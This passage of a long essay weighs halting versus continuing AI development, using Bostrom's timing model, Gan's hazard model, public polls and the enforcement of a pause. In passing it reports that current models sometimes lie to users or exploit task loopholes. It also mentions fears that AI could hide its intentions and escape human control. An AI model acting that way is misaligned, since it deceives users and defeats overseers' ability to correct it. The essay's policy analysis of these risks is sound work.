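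Stefánsson concedes that a defender might live with this violation, but it creates a practical problem. A regulator can't safely judge chemicals one by one and would have to consider every chemical anyone might ever submit. A fixed risk budget is a more realistic solution. Once the regulator approves the new weedkiller, it has used 0.8 percentage points of its 1% budget, including the old insecticide's share, so it must refuse the new insecticide. The order of applications then decides which chemical farmers get, which is a milder form of the advantage that old power plants had over new ones.

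According to Stefánsson, Steel accepts that his own interpretation of the precautionary principle implies Peterson's precautionary condition, so the theorem applies to it even though it passes the consistency test. Steel told Stefánsson that he takes these results to show which parts of standard decision theory a defender of the principle must give up. That answer is coherent, but giving up transitivity would be a major concession.

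### Putting one kind of reasoning first

Bartha and DesRoches (2021) proposed avoiding catastrophe first and using expected value only after that. Taken strictly, this means an option with a 1.0% chance of catastrophe is better than one with a 1.1% chance of the same catastrophe, however great the second option's benefits. The ranking has no cycles, but it rules out trade-offs that most defenders of precaution want to allow.

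Stewart discusses the opposite order, for cases where the evidence supports a range of probabilities. The regulator first keeps every option that has the highest expected value for at least one probability in the range, then picks the one whose lowest expected value across that range is highest. In this invented example, the chance that a new technology is dangerous lies between 1% and 20%.

| Option | If safe | If dangerous | Expected value at 1% | Expected value at 20% |
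|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 10 | −100 | 8.9 | −12 |
| Small trial | 5 | −10 | 4.85 | 2 |
| Ban | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Building now is best at the low end of the range and the trial is best at the high end. The ban is never best, so it is eliminated. The trial is then chosen because its lowest expected value is 2, compared with −12 for building now. Maximin would have selected the ban.

This procedure needs neither a default option nor a harm filter. It doesn't fully satisfy Peterson's precautionary condition, because its first stage can eliminate a safer option. It also requires a range of probabilities, and the answer depends on that range. If the evidence allowed any probability from 0 to 100%, all three options would pass the first stage and the procedure would select the ban, as maximin does.

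## 2019 to 2026: whether building AI or halting it is the new and imposed risk

People can use a default option to choose between halting AI and continuing to build it only if they agree which of the two counts as "not acting". They have disagreed about this since at least 2019.

That year ITIF, an American think tank for science and technology policy, published *Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, by Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin. They argued that precautionary policies make AI slower and more expensive to develop, raise prices for consumers and weaken countries that compete with China. They preferred an "innovation principle", which holds that most innovations benefit society and pose only modest risks, so governments should remove obstacles to them and add safeguards where necessary. Under this principle, development goes ahead by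 default, and anyone who wants a restriction has to argue for it.

That may be a sensible default for most innovations, but the dispute is about whether advanced AI is an exception. Many of the ten complaints are about ordinary drawbacks of delay, such as fewer products to choose from, which most people would accept to avoid a real danger of catastrophe.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. The letter left existing systems in use, so it had a different default, the AI of early 2023. About 60% of people in one poll supported the idea, according to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026). The leading laboratories did not pause.

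Ethics Unwrapped, an educational programme at the University of Texas, later applied Sunstein's objection to AI. It argued that strict controls would sacrifice benefits such as faster vaccine development, and that experts disagree too much for anyone to judge whether that loss would be worse than the harm from AI. It concluded that the precautionary principle probably gives little help.

### Surgery or Russian roulette

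The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who devised the reversal test with Toby Ord, denies that there is a safe choice, though people who want a halt often assume that halting is one. He had long warned that *superintelligence*, meaning AI far more capable than people in nearly every field, might wipe out humanity. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) still takes that danger seriously, but he also counts the people superintelligence might save. About 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes.

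Critics have compared building superintelligence to Russian roulette, in which a healthy person risks death for nothing. Bostrom compares it to risky surgery for severe heart disease. The patient might die during the operation, but without it they face a small risk of death every day, and the disease will eventually kill them. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a worldwide ban, called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom replies that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", since everyone now alive will otherwise die within decades.

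His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left to live. If the launch succeeds, medicine might keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate people would live another 1,400 years on average. If *x* is the probability that the launch immediately kills everyone, it raises life expectancy when

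(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any *x* below about 97%.

The general version uses *m*₀ for the yearly risk of death without superintelligence and *m*₁ for the risk after a successful launch. If the risk stays constant, life expectancy is 1 divided by the risk. Bostrom also gives each year of life a quality, *q*₀ before the launch and *q*₁ after it. Never launching is then worth *q*₀/*m*₀, and launching is worth (1 − *x*) × *q*₁/*m*₁. Launching is better when

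*x* < 1 − (*q*₀*m*₁)/(*q*₁*m*₀)

The table applies this formula to two levels of medical success.

| Remaining life expectancy after a successful launch | Break-even risk if life is as good as now | Break-even risk if life is twice as good |
|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97% | 99% |
| 60 years | 33% | 67% |

Even if superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, launching it would raise life expectancy unless it had more than a one-in-three chance of killing everyone.

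### When to launch

Few people face a choice between now and never, so Bostrom also asks how long to wait if safety research reduces the risk by a fixed fraction each year. Waiting makes the launch safer, but some people die in the meantime. If *p*₀ is the risk at the start and *r* is the continuous rate at which it falls, the best delay is

*t*\* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. This means waiting until the risk has fallen to (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*). The next table works this out for several rates of progress.

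| Yearly fall in risk | Launch once the risk is down to | Best wait from 20% | Best wait from 50% | Best wait from 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | none | 31 years |
| 5% | 32% | none | 9 years | 21 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9 years | 15 years |
| 50% | 3% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |

If the risk starts at 50%, the wait is longest when safety research makes moderate progress, because waiting is pointless when progress is very slow and soon becomes unnecessary when it is very fast. With no progress, the threshold returns to 97%.

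In Bostrom's analysis, caring less about the distant future usually lengthens the wait, as does being reluctant to gamble one's present life for a much longer one. He also expects safety research to speed up once researchers can study a system that is ready to launch. He therefore suggests an approach he summarizes as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly to that point and then pausing for a few months or years, depending on what tests reveal.

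One of Bostrom's simplifications overstates how many people would die during a short wait. He assumes a constant risk of death that gives people 40 more years on average, which means that 2.5% of them die every year. The real figure of 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or 0.75% of the world's population, because most people are young enough to have decades left. If the risk from AI fell by 10% a year, putting the real death rate in his formula would make it worth waiting today if the risk was above about 6%, instead of 19%. That threshold would rise as the people now alive grew older. The correction favours longer pauses than Bostrom's tables do, but people would still die during a halt.

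### Future people and the 97% figure

Bostrom explicitly counts only people alive now and leaves future generations for later work. This limit matters because extinction would prevent all future lives, while a delay would prevent few.

Suppose we add to his first model that each person values humanity's survival as much as *W* extra years of life, and that humanity survives if nobody builds superintelligence. Never launching is worth 40 + *W* years, and launching is worth (1 − *x*) × (1,400 + *W*) years.

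| Value of humanity's survival to each person, in years of life | Break-even risk |
|---|---|
| 0 | 97% |
| 1,400 | 49% |
| 10,000 | 12% |
| 100,000 | 1.3% |

The break-even risk would be higher if humanity might also die out without superintelligence, for example from an engineered pandemic. Bostrom thinks such dangers are likely to grow.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who counts Bostrom among his main influences, attacked the paper angrily in *Full speed ahead!*. He objects that the model ignores what people want, including their wishes for future generations. He thinks most people would find it absurd to accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000. He also complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. Häggström accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to consent would amount to a ban, but he thinks developers should at least have the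 informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

Under Bostrom's assumptions, launching would raise life expectancy at any risk below 97%. In an online discussion of the paper, he denied that this figure shows what risk is acceptable. He added that he wouldn't endorse counting only people now alive as the whole of ethics, though it might be part of a more plausible view.

Because of these concessions, the tables offer little guidance on policy, and Bostrom himself writes that they don't support any particular one. His objection to treating a halt as the default is stronger because it doesn't depend on the tables. If superintelligence could cure diseases that nothing else will cure in time, people would die under a halt who could have been saved, even if the halt is called "not acting".

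### Which option is new?

Nobody has lived with superintelligence, so it would be new in the sense that matters to Grant and Quiggin, who used memories of past surprises to justify caution. Experts even disagree about whether it would be dangerous. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which applies the precautionary principle in international law to AI, distinguishes disputes over whether a threat exists from disputes over how likely it is.

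A worldwide halt would also be new. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* concedes that restricting research and halting for decades might seem extreme. Governments have restricted particular weapons, but they have never enforced a worldwide halt to progress in a technology with so many everyday uses. They could be surprised by how people evade the halt or what it takes to enforce it.

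Which option counts as the departure depends on what one takes as the default.

| Default option | What counts as the new risk | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The world before AI | All AI, including what people use today | Withdraw existing systems as well as halting |
| Present systems | More capable systems | Halt |
| The present rate of progress | Any enforced change of pace | Continue |

The third default is the weakest of these. People have some reason to trust a technology they know well, but a steady rate of progress keeps producing systems that nobody has used. Quiggin similarly argued that continuing to emit greenhouse gases is a familiar policy that leads to unfamiliar conditions. Present systems have a better claim to trust, since millions of people have used them and found many of their faults. But the newest have been in use for only months, and some of their dangers may take longer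 to appear.

Proposals for a halt don't simply freeze what exists. Under the plan in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), people could keep applying narrow AI systems to problems in biology and medicine. More activities would become legal as researchers came to understand AI better, and the halt could end once there was justified confidence that advanced AI wouldn't cause a catastrophe. Someone would have to judge how dangerous each system is to decide whether to allow it, and the system's age would be at most one piece of evidence.

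These exceptions also reduce the harm that Bostrom attributes to waiting, because a narrow system that finds a cancer drug saves lives during the halt. Bostrom agrees that effective treatments for ageing developed without superintelligence could justify a much longer delay, but he doubts that new medicines would reach most of the world quickly.

### The reversal test and the pace of AI

The reversal test is to ask people who oppose a change in one direction whether they would welcome a change in the other. It suits the pace of AI well. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll in which 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast, 8% said too slowly and 27% said the pace was about right. The last group has to explain why neither a faster nor a slower pace would be better. Nobody chose the present pace for the public's benefit. It results from investors'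 hopes, the supply of chips and rivalry between companies and countries, so it would be a coincidence if it were close to the best one.

Some of the 27% might explain their view by arguing that any attempt to change the pace would do more harm than good, whatever the ideal pace is. They would need evidence for that claim about the side effects of government action. Bostrom passes his own test, because in many of his scenarios it would be better to reach superintelligence sooner than the present pace allows.

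The same test can apply to the *level* of AI. People who oppose systems more capable than today's, but would not withdraw any of today's, are claiming that the present level is about right. The 2023 letter set the limit at GPT-4, but a halt at the systems of 2026 would permit far more capable ones, so the limit seems to reflect what people are used to more than a judgement about safety.

The International Agreement proposal partly answers this by arguing that it is better to stop too early than too late, because dangerous abilities are so hard to predict. That is a reason to leave a margin of safety, which could require withdrawing some existing systems. It doesn't show that the best level to stop at is the one AI has reached when governments agree.

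### Models already on the market

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, favours some existing AI over new AI. Since August 2025, developers have had to comply with its rules for general-purpose models when they release a new one, but they have until August 2027 for models that were already on the market. The Act also has stricter rules for "high-risk" uses such as screening job applicants. If a private employer is already using such a system when those rules take effect, the rules apply to it only if its design later changes significantly.

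The second exemption works like the one for old American power plants, whose owners lost it if they made a "major modification". An employer may therefore put off improving an old system, even if the improvement would make it fairer. The effect is probably smaller than with power plants, because companies replace software much sooner than boilers. The extra two years for general-purpose models also end on a set date, while the power-plant exemption had no end date.

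A halt at present systems could create a much larger advantage of this kind. The companies that own today's best models could keep selling them, while a newcomer with a safer design might not be allowed to train it. To avoid this, governments would have to judge old and new models by the same safety standard.

The novelty of advanced AI therefore justifies testing it, as with other untried technologies. Justifying a halt also requires showing that keeping AI at its current level would be safer, which the newness of superintelligence can't establish. Someone who prefers a halt because governments could later lift it is arguing from reversibility rather than novelty.

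### Who endangers whom?

The difference between building AI and halting it is clearer if the baseline concerns risks that people impose on others. A handful of companies are trying to build superintelligence, and if it killed everyone, the victims would include billions of people who never agreed to the attempt. Nobody imposes ageing on anyone, so although the 170,000 daily deaths are terrible, on this view the developers can't cite them as though someone were killing those people.

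The developers also find it hard to deny the risk. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within ten years above 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Elon Musk, who runs a rival developer, has put the danger as high as 20%. Other experts disagree sharply. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists the computer scientist Yann LeCun at below 0.01%. But someone who believes the risk is 10% can't cite LeCun's estimate to justify building anyway. Even spread over ten years, a 10% risk is far greater than the yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 to which the factory in the earlier example exposed its neighbours.

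Bostrom's comparison with surgery leaves out the difference between accepting a risk and imposing it on others. A heart patient decides for herself, and nobody else dies if the operation fails. With superintelligence, a few developers would impose the risk on everyone at once, including people who had refused it. Comparing AI development to Russian roulette has the same flaw if the players aim only at themselves. The comparison fits better if they aim at a crowd, though it still leaves out that everyone in the crowd already has a fatal illness.

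As with the factory, the answer depends on how much extra weight an imposed death gets. Suppose a ten-year delay would cut the chance of extinction from 5% to 0.5%. With 8.2 billion people alive, the delay would prevent about 370 million deaths on average. At the present rate, about 620 million people would die of other causes during those ten years. Even if superintelligence would have saved all of them from its first day, the delay is justified for anyone who counts an imposed death as more than 1.7 deaths from disease. If the only choices were this delay and an immediate launch, someone who counts the deaths equally would launch.

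Bostrom came close to using this distinction. In the online discussion, a critic pointed out that the first model gives the same score to a 97% chance of killing everyone and to the certainty of killing 97% of people so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Bostrom replied that killing a random group of people might differ morally from allowing technological progress to continue. A government that permits AI research may only be allowing progress, but a company that launches a system it thinks has a large chance of killing everyone is doing more than that.

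### A fair exchange of risks

The developers have a better defence under Hansson's test, which is whether a risk belongs to a fair system that benefits the person exposed. If superintelligence would cure everybody's diseases, each person might gain from the gamble. Bostrom notes that the old, the sick and the poor have the most to gain from an early launch and the least to lose. The table applies his first model to people of different ages, using round numbers for their remaining years.

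| | Years left without superintelligence | Break-even risk if a successful launch gives everyone 1,400 years | Break-even risk if it adds 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A child | 70 | 95% | 22% |
| The average person | 40 | 97% | 33% |
| An 80-year-old | 9 | 99% | 69% |

If the risk is 30% and medicine would add only 20 years, the launch raises life expectancy for the average person and the 80-year-old but lowers it for the child. Like the resident with asthma who lived near the factory, the child could complain that other people's gains come from endangering her. At a risk of 10%, everyone in the table would gain, provided the benefits reached them all. A developer who relies on this defence would therefore have to ensure that poor countries get the medicines too.

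The defence is also based only on each person's life expectancy. A grandmother might gain 14 years on average from a launch and still refuse it because it could kill her grandchildren, so her own life expectancy can't establish that the exchange is fair to her.

A halt also imposes on people. Governments would stop developers from working, by force if necessary, and so keep patients from getting whatever the developers might have invented. Patients would lose a great deal, but the case resembles stopping Foot's driver, who could reach the people he wanted to save only by running someone over. Patients have no claim to a cure whose development puts the rest of the world at risk. Their claim to narrow medical AI that endangers nobody else is much stronger, and the imposed-risk baseline gives governments no reason to halt that work.

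The baseline would stop favouring a halt if enforcing the halt put outsiders in serious danger, for instance by starting a war with a country that refused to join. The governments enforcing the halt would then be imposing a risk too, and would owe those outsiders a justification.

### What risk the public accepts

Nobody has held the worldwide vote that Häggström wants, but pollsters have asked Americans and Australians related questions. In the most useful survey, respondents weighed the risk against what they would lose by avoiding it. Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, reports that 80% of 933 Australians would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to reduce the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. Even a 50-year delay had majority support. Half the respondents wouldn't accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate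 change and living 20 years longer.

These answers differ greatly from the results of Bostrom's first models. For 20 extra years of life, his break-even risk was 33%. His basic timing model favours launching at once over waiting ten years, because people now alive gain an average of 1,330 more years with an immediate launch and 1,094 with the delay. Some of the gap may come from the survey. A "catastrophe" could be less than extinction, though that makes the refusals more striking. People may also have doubted that they would receive the benefits, since only 23% trusted technology companies to make AI safe. But the answers fit Häggström's claim that people care about more than their own life expectancy.

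Two larger or more regular surveys asked simpler questions. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 American adults from late 2025. In Australia, the Lowy Institute's *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* (2026) repeated a question from 2024.

| Survey | Question, in short | Answers |
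|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, United States | When should anyone develop superhuman AI? | 64% said only once it is proven safe and controllable, or never; 5% said as quickly as possible |
| Noetel, Australia | Would you support a ten-year delay to cut catastrophic risk from 5% to 0.5%? | 80% said yes |
| Labow, United States | Is AI developing too fast, too slowly or about right? | 64% too fast, 8% too slowly, 27% about right |
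| Lowy Institute, Australia | Do AI's potential benefits to society outweigh its potential risks, or the reverse? | 64% said the risks were greater, up from 52% in 2024; 34% said the benefits were |

The wording affects what each result can support. The Future of Life Institute wrote the 2023 letter, so it had its own view, and it gave people short descriptions of the technology before asking its questions. Its 64% combines those who would wait for proof with those who would never allow superhuman AI. The question also mentioned no downside to waiting. Someone who thinks AI is developing too fast may only want it to slow down. In September 2026, a poll in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

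People may also hold these opinions loosely. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a survey of 3,008 American voters in which 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important political issues. Voters might answer differently if they had thought longer about what people would lose from a halt, or about what extinction would mean.

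A poll isn't consent in any case, because people consent by learning what something involves and then agreeing to have it happen to them. A majority also can't give up a minority's right not to be endangered, and the two countries contain fewer than one in twenty of the world's people. The surveys are better evidence that developers don't have the public's agreement, even in the country where most of the leading companies are based.

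The imposed-risk baseline therefore holds only in a limited form. It places the burden on developers to show that their systems are safe enough, or that the exchange is fair to the people they endanger, and it supports a halt until they do. It gives little support to a permanent ban, because a developer who showed either would no longer be wronging anyone.

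## 2023 to 2026: whether only one side of an AI halt is irreversible or catastrophic

A government that applies a harm filter judges a danger by how bad the harm would be, regardless of who creates it. The filter helps the government choose if exactly one of the options carries a harm that passes it. Supporters of a halt often assume that continuing AI development is the only such option, because it might end in extinction while a pause seems to cause only a delay.

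### Permanent harms on both sides

Extinction and a permanent loss of human control over AI would both meet any test for irreversible harm, even if people survived the loss of control. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* presents a draft treaty along with evidence that the danger is credible. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, 38% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), the safety researcher Geoffrey Irving puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI will kill everyone at about 50%.

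These are opinions, but there is also a plausible mechanism. Training sets the billions or trillions of numbers that determine a model's behaviour, and nobody can adjust these by hand to give the model a chosen goal. Current models sometimes lie to users or exploit loopholes in their tasks, despite their developers' efforts to prevent it. This probably meets Hopster's minimum level of plausibility, although today's misbehaviour is only indirect evidence about far more capable systems.

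A halt could cause permanent harm too.

| Option | Permanent harm | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | Extinction or lasting loss of control | Expert opinion, a plausible mechanism, misbehaviour in current models |
| Continue | Lasting tyranny by whoever controls the strongest AI | AI makes mass surveillance and propaganda easier |
| Halt | Deaths that better AI would have prevented | About 170,000 people die every day, but nobody knows how many of them AI would save, or how soon |
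| Halt | Permanent loss of advanced AI | Some moratoriums on other technologies have lasted for decades |
| Halt | Lasting tyranny by whoever enforces the halt | A long halt may require intrusive monitoring |

A filter that counts every serious permanent harm therefore rules out both options. A defender could narrow it to permanent harms to humanity as a whole, which would exclude individual deaths. The filter would then allow a pause unless the pause led to tyranny or never ended.

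### Do pauses end?

In 2023 the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued that a temporary pause could easily become an indefinite one. After the 2011 Fukushima accident, Germany announced a three-month nuclear moratorium that became part of a plan to close all its reactors. Bans on human cloning have also lasted. But scientists soon ended their 1974 moratorium on splicing genes from different organisms, and the American government's 2014 moratorium on funding experiments that make viruses more dangerous lasted three years. Barnett estimated a 10% to 50% chance that society would hold back advanced AI for more than ten years with no fixed end date.

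A handful of cases can't show how often pauses last. Germany is also a weaker precedent than it looks, because it had passed a law to phase out nuclear power in 2002 and in 2010 had only postponed the closures. A lasting ban may still be reversible, since Germany could build reactors again, though it would take many years.

Barnett was more persuasive about how a pause would end. Many people fear that an AI system could hide its intentions even under close inspection, and nobody knows how to prove that it isn't. If the law requires proof of safety before development resumes, the pause may last for decades because no proof arrives. In late 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely, as well as strong public support. Those conditions could also take decades to meet.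 A pause with a fixed end date is easier to reverse, because it lapses unless somebody renews it.

Restarting may also be difficult for economic reasons. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, the pseudonymous writer wolajacy (2026) argues that rapid progress depends on a surge of investment that would be hard to revive. A pause would probably bring an "AI winter", in which funding dries up and progress depends on gradual improvements in computer chips. But if chips kept improving, the result would be a long delay rather than a permanent loss.

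Bostrom worries about nearly the opposite problem, which researchers call an *overhang*. If chips and algorithms keep improving during a pause, AI could leap forward when the pause ends, which might be more dangerous than steady progress. Barnett thought governments that foresaw such a leap might not dare to lift the pause. But a collapse in investment would shrink the overhang, so a critic can't give both objections full weight.

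In *Live disagreements with people around me*, the researcher Katja Grace (2026) thinks there is little risk of a pause lasting extremely long, because people won't forget about advanced AI if it is as valuable as its supporters believe. She compares people who fear such a pause to someone on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames for fear of never getting warm again. She also objects that these critics trust the present generation much more than later ones to decide.

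This is a good answer to the fear that humanity will *never* return to AI. It is a weaker answer to the fear of a 50-year delay, because most people now alive would die before it ended.

The acceptable risk that a pause becomes permanent depends partly on how good life would be without superintelligence. Suppose a future with safe superintelligence is worth 100 and extinction is worth 0. Suppose also that a pause would reduce the risk of extinction to 5% but might turn into a permanent ban. The table shows the probability of a permanent ban above which pausing has a lower expected value than launching at once.

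| Value of a future without superintelligence | If launching now carries a 20% risk of extinction | If launching now carries a 50% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 47% |
| 25 | 21% | 64% |
| 50 | 33% | any chance short of certainty |
| 80 | any chance short of certainty | any chance, even certainty |

Wolajacy wrote that never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction, and so belongs near the top of the table. Someone who thinks humanity could flourish without superintelligence belongs near the bottom, and can support a pause that may well become permanent.

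### When another month is worth it

Even a pause that is certain to end carries some danger, since people die during it and the AI already in use may cause a disaster. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan builds a model to compare this danger with what a delay can achieve. Gan defines a catastrophe as an irreversible loss of human control over AI and distinguishes two sources of it. *State hazard* comes from the existence of an AI model of a given ability, and it accumulates every month. *Step hazard* comes from advancing to a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows, and it depends on how far AI advances rather than how fast.

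During a pause, the step hazard stops but the state hazard continues. Going more slowly without doing extra safety research therefore makes a catastrophe more likely, because it adds months of state hazard and leaves the steps as dangerous as before. In simplified terms, another month of pausing is worth it if that month's research reduces the hazard still ahead by more than the state hazard the month adds.

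In Gan's main scenario, a company that put all its computing power into safety research would halve the hazard every 2.9 months, or cut it by about 21% a month. Hazards add up over time, and a total hazard of *H* gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e<sup>−*H*</sup>. Developing AI at full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe in this scenario, so *H* is 1.39. The table shows how much hazard one month of research removes at that rate and at a tenth of it.

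| Chance of catastrophe still ahead | Total hazard | Removed by a month of research | Removed if research is a tenth as productive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.39 | 0.29 | 0.033 |
| 20% | 0.22 | 0.047 | 0.005 |
| 5% | 0.051 | 0.011 | 0.001 |
| 2% | 0.020 | 0.004 | 0.0005 |

Suppose each month of standing still adds a hazard of 0.01, or about a 1% chance of catastrophe. The pause should then continue until the remaining risk falls to about 5% if safety research is productive, but only to about 35% if the research is a tenth as productive. This calculation holds the monthly hazard constant, although safety research would probably reduce it too.

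Counting ordinary deaths hardly changes the result. About 0.06% of the world's population dies each month, so even if superintelligence would end all deaths at once, waiting would add only that much to the average person's monthly risk of dying. If that were the only danger of pausing, the pause should continue until the remaining risk was about 0.3% at the faster rate of research, or 2.6% at the slower one. Starting from a 75% risk, this would take roughly two years at the faster rate or 14 at the slower, if the rates stayed constant. Someone who cares only about people now alive can therefore still favour a pause.

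The rate of progress is the weakest part of the argument. Nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the danger, and Gan bases the scenario on the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development.

Because of this uncertainty, a government may be unable to keep a promise of both safety and speed. The scenario caps the monthly hazard and requires that no stage of AI development arrive more than 12 months late. That deadline is based on an estimate that a rival country would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. Without protection, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the cap allows. Reducing the danger to the cap would take at least 17.2 months of pure safety research. Full-speed development takes 18 months, so the deadline allows 30 months in total. If research is less than 0.57 times as productive as the scenario assumes,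 no policy can meet both the cap and the deadline.

Gan suggests doing the safety research first. Computing power quadruples every year in the scenario, so a company that starts a year late can follow its original path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest to make AI safer. One version of this plan cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, even if research is only just productive enough for the plan to work. Customers would lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years. But the plan relies on computing power growing during the delay, which it wouldn't if a pause frightened investors away.

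### Anthropic's six-week delay

At the end of November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Smaller-scale research continues. The delay is a small real case, but it is voluntary, so it isn't an AI halt in the strict sense.

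Because so much other research continues, the delay may postpone dangerous capabilities by much less than six weeks. Suppose it postpones them by three days.

Even if superintelligence would have prevented every death from its first day, a three-day delay would lose about 510,000 lives. With 8.2 billion people alive, the delay would have to reduce the risk of extinction by only about 1 in 16,000 to save as many lives as it lost. Whether it does depends mainly on what Anthropic's staff achieve in those six weeks, not on the three days. It is too early to tell from this case whether pauses end on time, because January hasn't come and "at least" allows an extension.

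### Pausing early or late

Bostrom favours a late pause, just before launch. His case relies on safety research making very rapid progress for a few weeks or months, then fast progress for about a year before the easier problems run out. Gan accepts that later research may be more productive, but points out that a late pause can't undo an earlier breach of the safety ceiling.

The chance to pause may also disappear. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, suggests that superintelligence could arrive by early 2028, and argues that in many scenarios the world can avoid catastrophe only by slowing or pausing development within the next 6 to 12 months. According to the draft agreement, monitoring will also become harder as powerful chips spread. A government that waits for better evidence might therefore lose its chance to stop, just as the government in the earlier valley example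 might lose its chance to build the dam.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, draws a more modest conclusion from this kind of risk. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), he recommends "building the brakes", which means gaining the ability to restrain AI if stronger evidence shows this is necessary. He argues that anyone who admits that survival might require restraint, but opposes all restraint, is in effect planning to die in the scenarios where it is required. This is a strong argument for preparing to stop, but it leaves open whether to stop now, unless the brakes will take longer to build than the time that remains.

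### Gardiner's three conditions

Considering only catastrophic outcomes excludes most of the drawbacks of a brief delay, but using maximin still requires a justification. Gardiner's principle justifies maximin if the choice meets three conditions.

*The probabilities are unreliable.* AI seems to meet this condition. Expert estimates of the risk of extinction range from below 0.01% to Irving's 50% and higher, and they depend on whether future safety research succeeds, which is unknown. The condition isn't met for people who are nearly certain that superintelligence would kill everyone, but they don't need a special principle to oppose building it.

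*The rejected option has an unacceptable outcome.* Extinction surely qualifies.

*Decision-makers care little for what they might gain beyond the guaranteed minimum.* This is the doubtful condition. A permanent ban would give up whatever superintelligence could do against disease and poverty, and nearly everyone cares about those. A one-year pause would give up much less, because it would only delay the benefits. For most people it resembles Gardiner's example of waiting two more years for luxury goods, but a patient who would die during that year has a great deal to lose.

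Exemptions can reduce the loss from a halt. At a conference in November 2026, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called for an indefinite pause on the largest training runs. Constantin (2026) reports in *Dan Hendrycks calls for a pause on frontier AI* that Hendrycks would exempt narrow systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, and let companies keep selling access to existing models. He added that the leading laboratories, apart from Google, assign few people to healthcare. If so, a pause in training would interrupt little medical work at those laboratories, though scientists elsewhere might still have to go without stronger general models.

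A short pause with such exemptions could therefore meet the third condition for many people. A permanent ban could meet it only for people who expect little from superintelligence or who, on Aldred's stricter reading, think no benefit can make up for risking extinction. Gardiner's principle also requires the halt's own worst outcome to be acceptable.

### How badly a halt could go

Bostrom lists 14 ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. Four concern only the campaign. For instance, if the campaign fails and no disaster follows, the public may ignore later warnings. Others, such as a recession or pointless paperwork, are serious but temporary. About half could contribute to a permanent catastrophe, mainly through oppressive enforcement, development by less careful people, or longer exposure to other dangers.

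**Enforcement.** Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, told Hendrycks at the same conference that enforcing a training ban would take "an exhaustive surveillance state". The draft agreement shows what enforcement might involve at first. It sets limits on the number of calculations used to train a model:

| Calculations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10<sup>22</sup> | No approval needed |
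| 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> | Only with approval and monitoring |
| Above 10<sup>24</sup> | Prohibited |

Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility. Inspectors would therefore mostly watch data centres. But governments would also restrict some research and use interviews and whistleblowers to detect violations. These measures could affect scientists who own no chips.

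Enforcement would have to become more intrusive over time. Barnett cited an estimate, based on image recognition, that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given result every nine months. If that continued for ten years, developers would need only about one ten-thousandth as much computing power for the same result. The restrictions on research could slow this trend, but Carlsmith notes that algorithmic research is much harder to monitor than chips. Hodak's warning is therefore more credible for a permanent ban than for a pause of a year or two.

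If only cautious companies or countries stop, others may overtake them. The draft agreement estimates that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. In *Against SURA*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) criticises people who want companies to stop regardless of what their rivals do. He prefers a worldwide pause. If that fails, he wants the leading safety-minded companies to pause together for as long as their lead lasts and use the time for AI safety research.

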